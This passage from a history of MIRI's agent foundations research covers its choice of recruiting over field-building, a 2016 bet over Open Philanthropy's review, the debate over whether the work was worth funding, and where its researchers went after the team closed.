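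He also found that someone interested in a problem only as mathematics could work all day on something very close to what MIRI wanted and produce nothing useful to it. In 2014 MIRI decided to put recruiting ahead of building a wider field where the two conflicted. Yudkowsky had never put much faith in influencing others and wanted a community that did the research. He told the 2013 meeting that he had little hope of taking an AI project that was about to destroy the world and making it safe by handing it a set of results.

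In 2016 MIRI's researchers and associates had two papers at a leading AI conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how well MIRI expected to do at publishing and earning academics' respect. A MIRI employee replied that it planned to publish more at such conferences, but that being outside a university let it do work that universities don't reward. It would therefore make little sense, the employee said, to recreate their pressure to publish. The critic welcomed the conference papers but thought there was still little evidence of good research on most outside measures, from academic endorsement to collaboration with industry. He bet \$1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the last. He lost, and the winner gave the money to MIRI.

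MIRI engaged academia early and got a modest response, but by 2018 it had given up on outreach as a goal. Soares wrote that MIRI aimed only to make direct progress on the core problems, not to build a field. He argued that many others were already building the field and that small groups had often been the ones to clear up a confused subject.

Later work suggests that it gave up something by doing so. Researchers at Google have since proved theorems about agents that predict themselves, and Duclaux and colleagues have corrected and machine-checked results on cooperation between programs. In both areas, somebody had already stated the problem exactly. Nobody has done that for logical counterfactuals, so universities might have helped much less there.

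### Whether the problems were worth the money

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that solving the agenda's problems would matter much for safety. If they were right, more time and people would have produced more theorems without making AI much safer.

MIRI's leaders have never quite agreed with this. When Soares admitted in 2020 that the underlying theory might be flawed, he was referring to the 2017 engineering project. The 2024 announcement described the team's output as "stellar" and expressed doubt only about whether it would be useful in time. One MIRI employee, speaking personally, later said that funding the team had clearly been worth it at the time, because it did a lot of good research and many of its ideas became basic to how people who work on AI discuss agency. The same employee thought the big research push of 2020 and 2021 had also been the right decision, though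 it produced essentially nothing.

That defence rests on the team's influence on how people think. In 2018 Soares had used a similar standard, which he called "deconfusion" and defined as making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He pointed out that somebody had now written down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematics, which nobody could do a few years earlier. By this standard the program did well for the money, since MIRI as a whole spent less in the four years to 2016 than in 2019 alone. But deconfusion was supposed to reach the people who build advanced AI before they built it, and Soares agreed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, though he said they weren't supposed to yet.

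### After MIRI

Garrabrant and the rest of the team left to work as independent researchers. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems could soon help with it. After talking to the team, he decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in the work, and began looking for one to handle their money. The researchers had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda. Another commenter thought this was fine, and that an umbrella organisation for people following their own ideas was the right place to start.

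Demski had no funding in August 2024. He opened an account on Patreon, where readers can support someone with monthly payments, and planned to work more openly, including by holding some of his research calls in public. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work. He did, and in 2025 he published the tiling theorems with Hsia and Rapoport.

The work had a main employer in 2014 but no longer does. Altair, Nayebi, and the pair Wyeth and Hutter work separately on different parts of it, and the Carnegie Mellon centre that Coefficient Giving funds covers conceptual research more broadly. Some of the funding comes in small, short-term grants. In December 2026, for example, cousin_it had a six-month grant from an organisation called Resolution for independent research in agent foundations.
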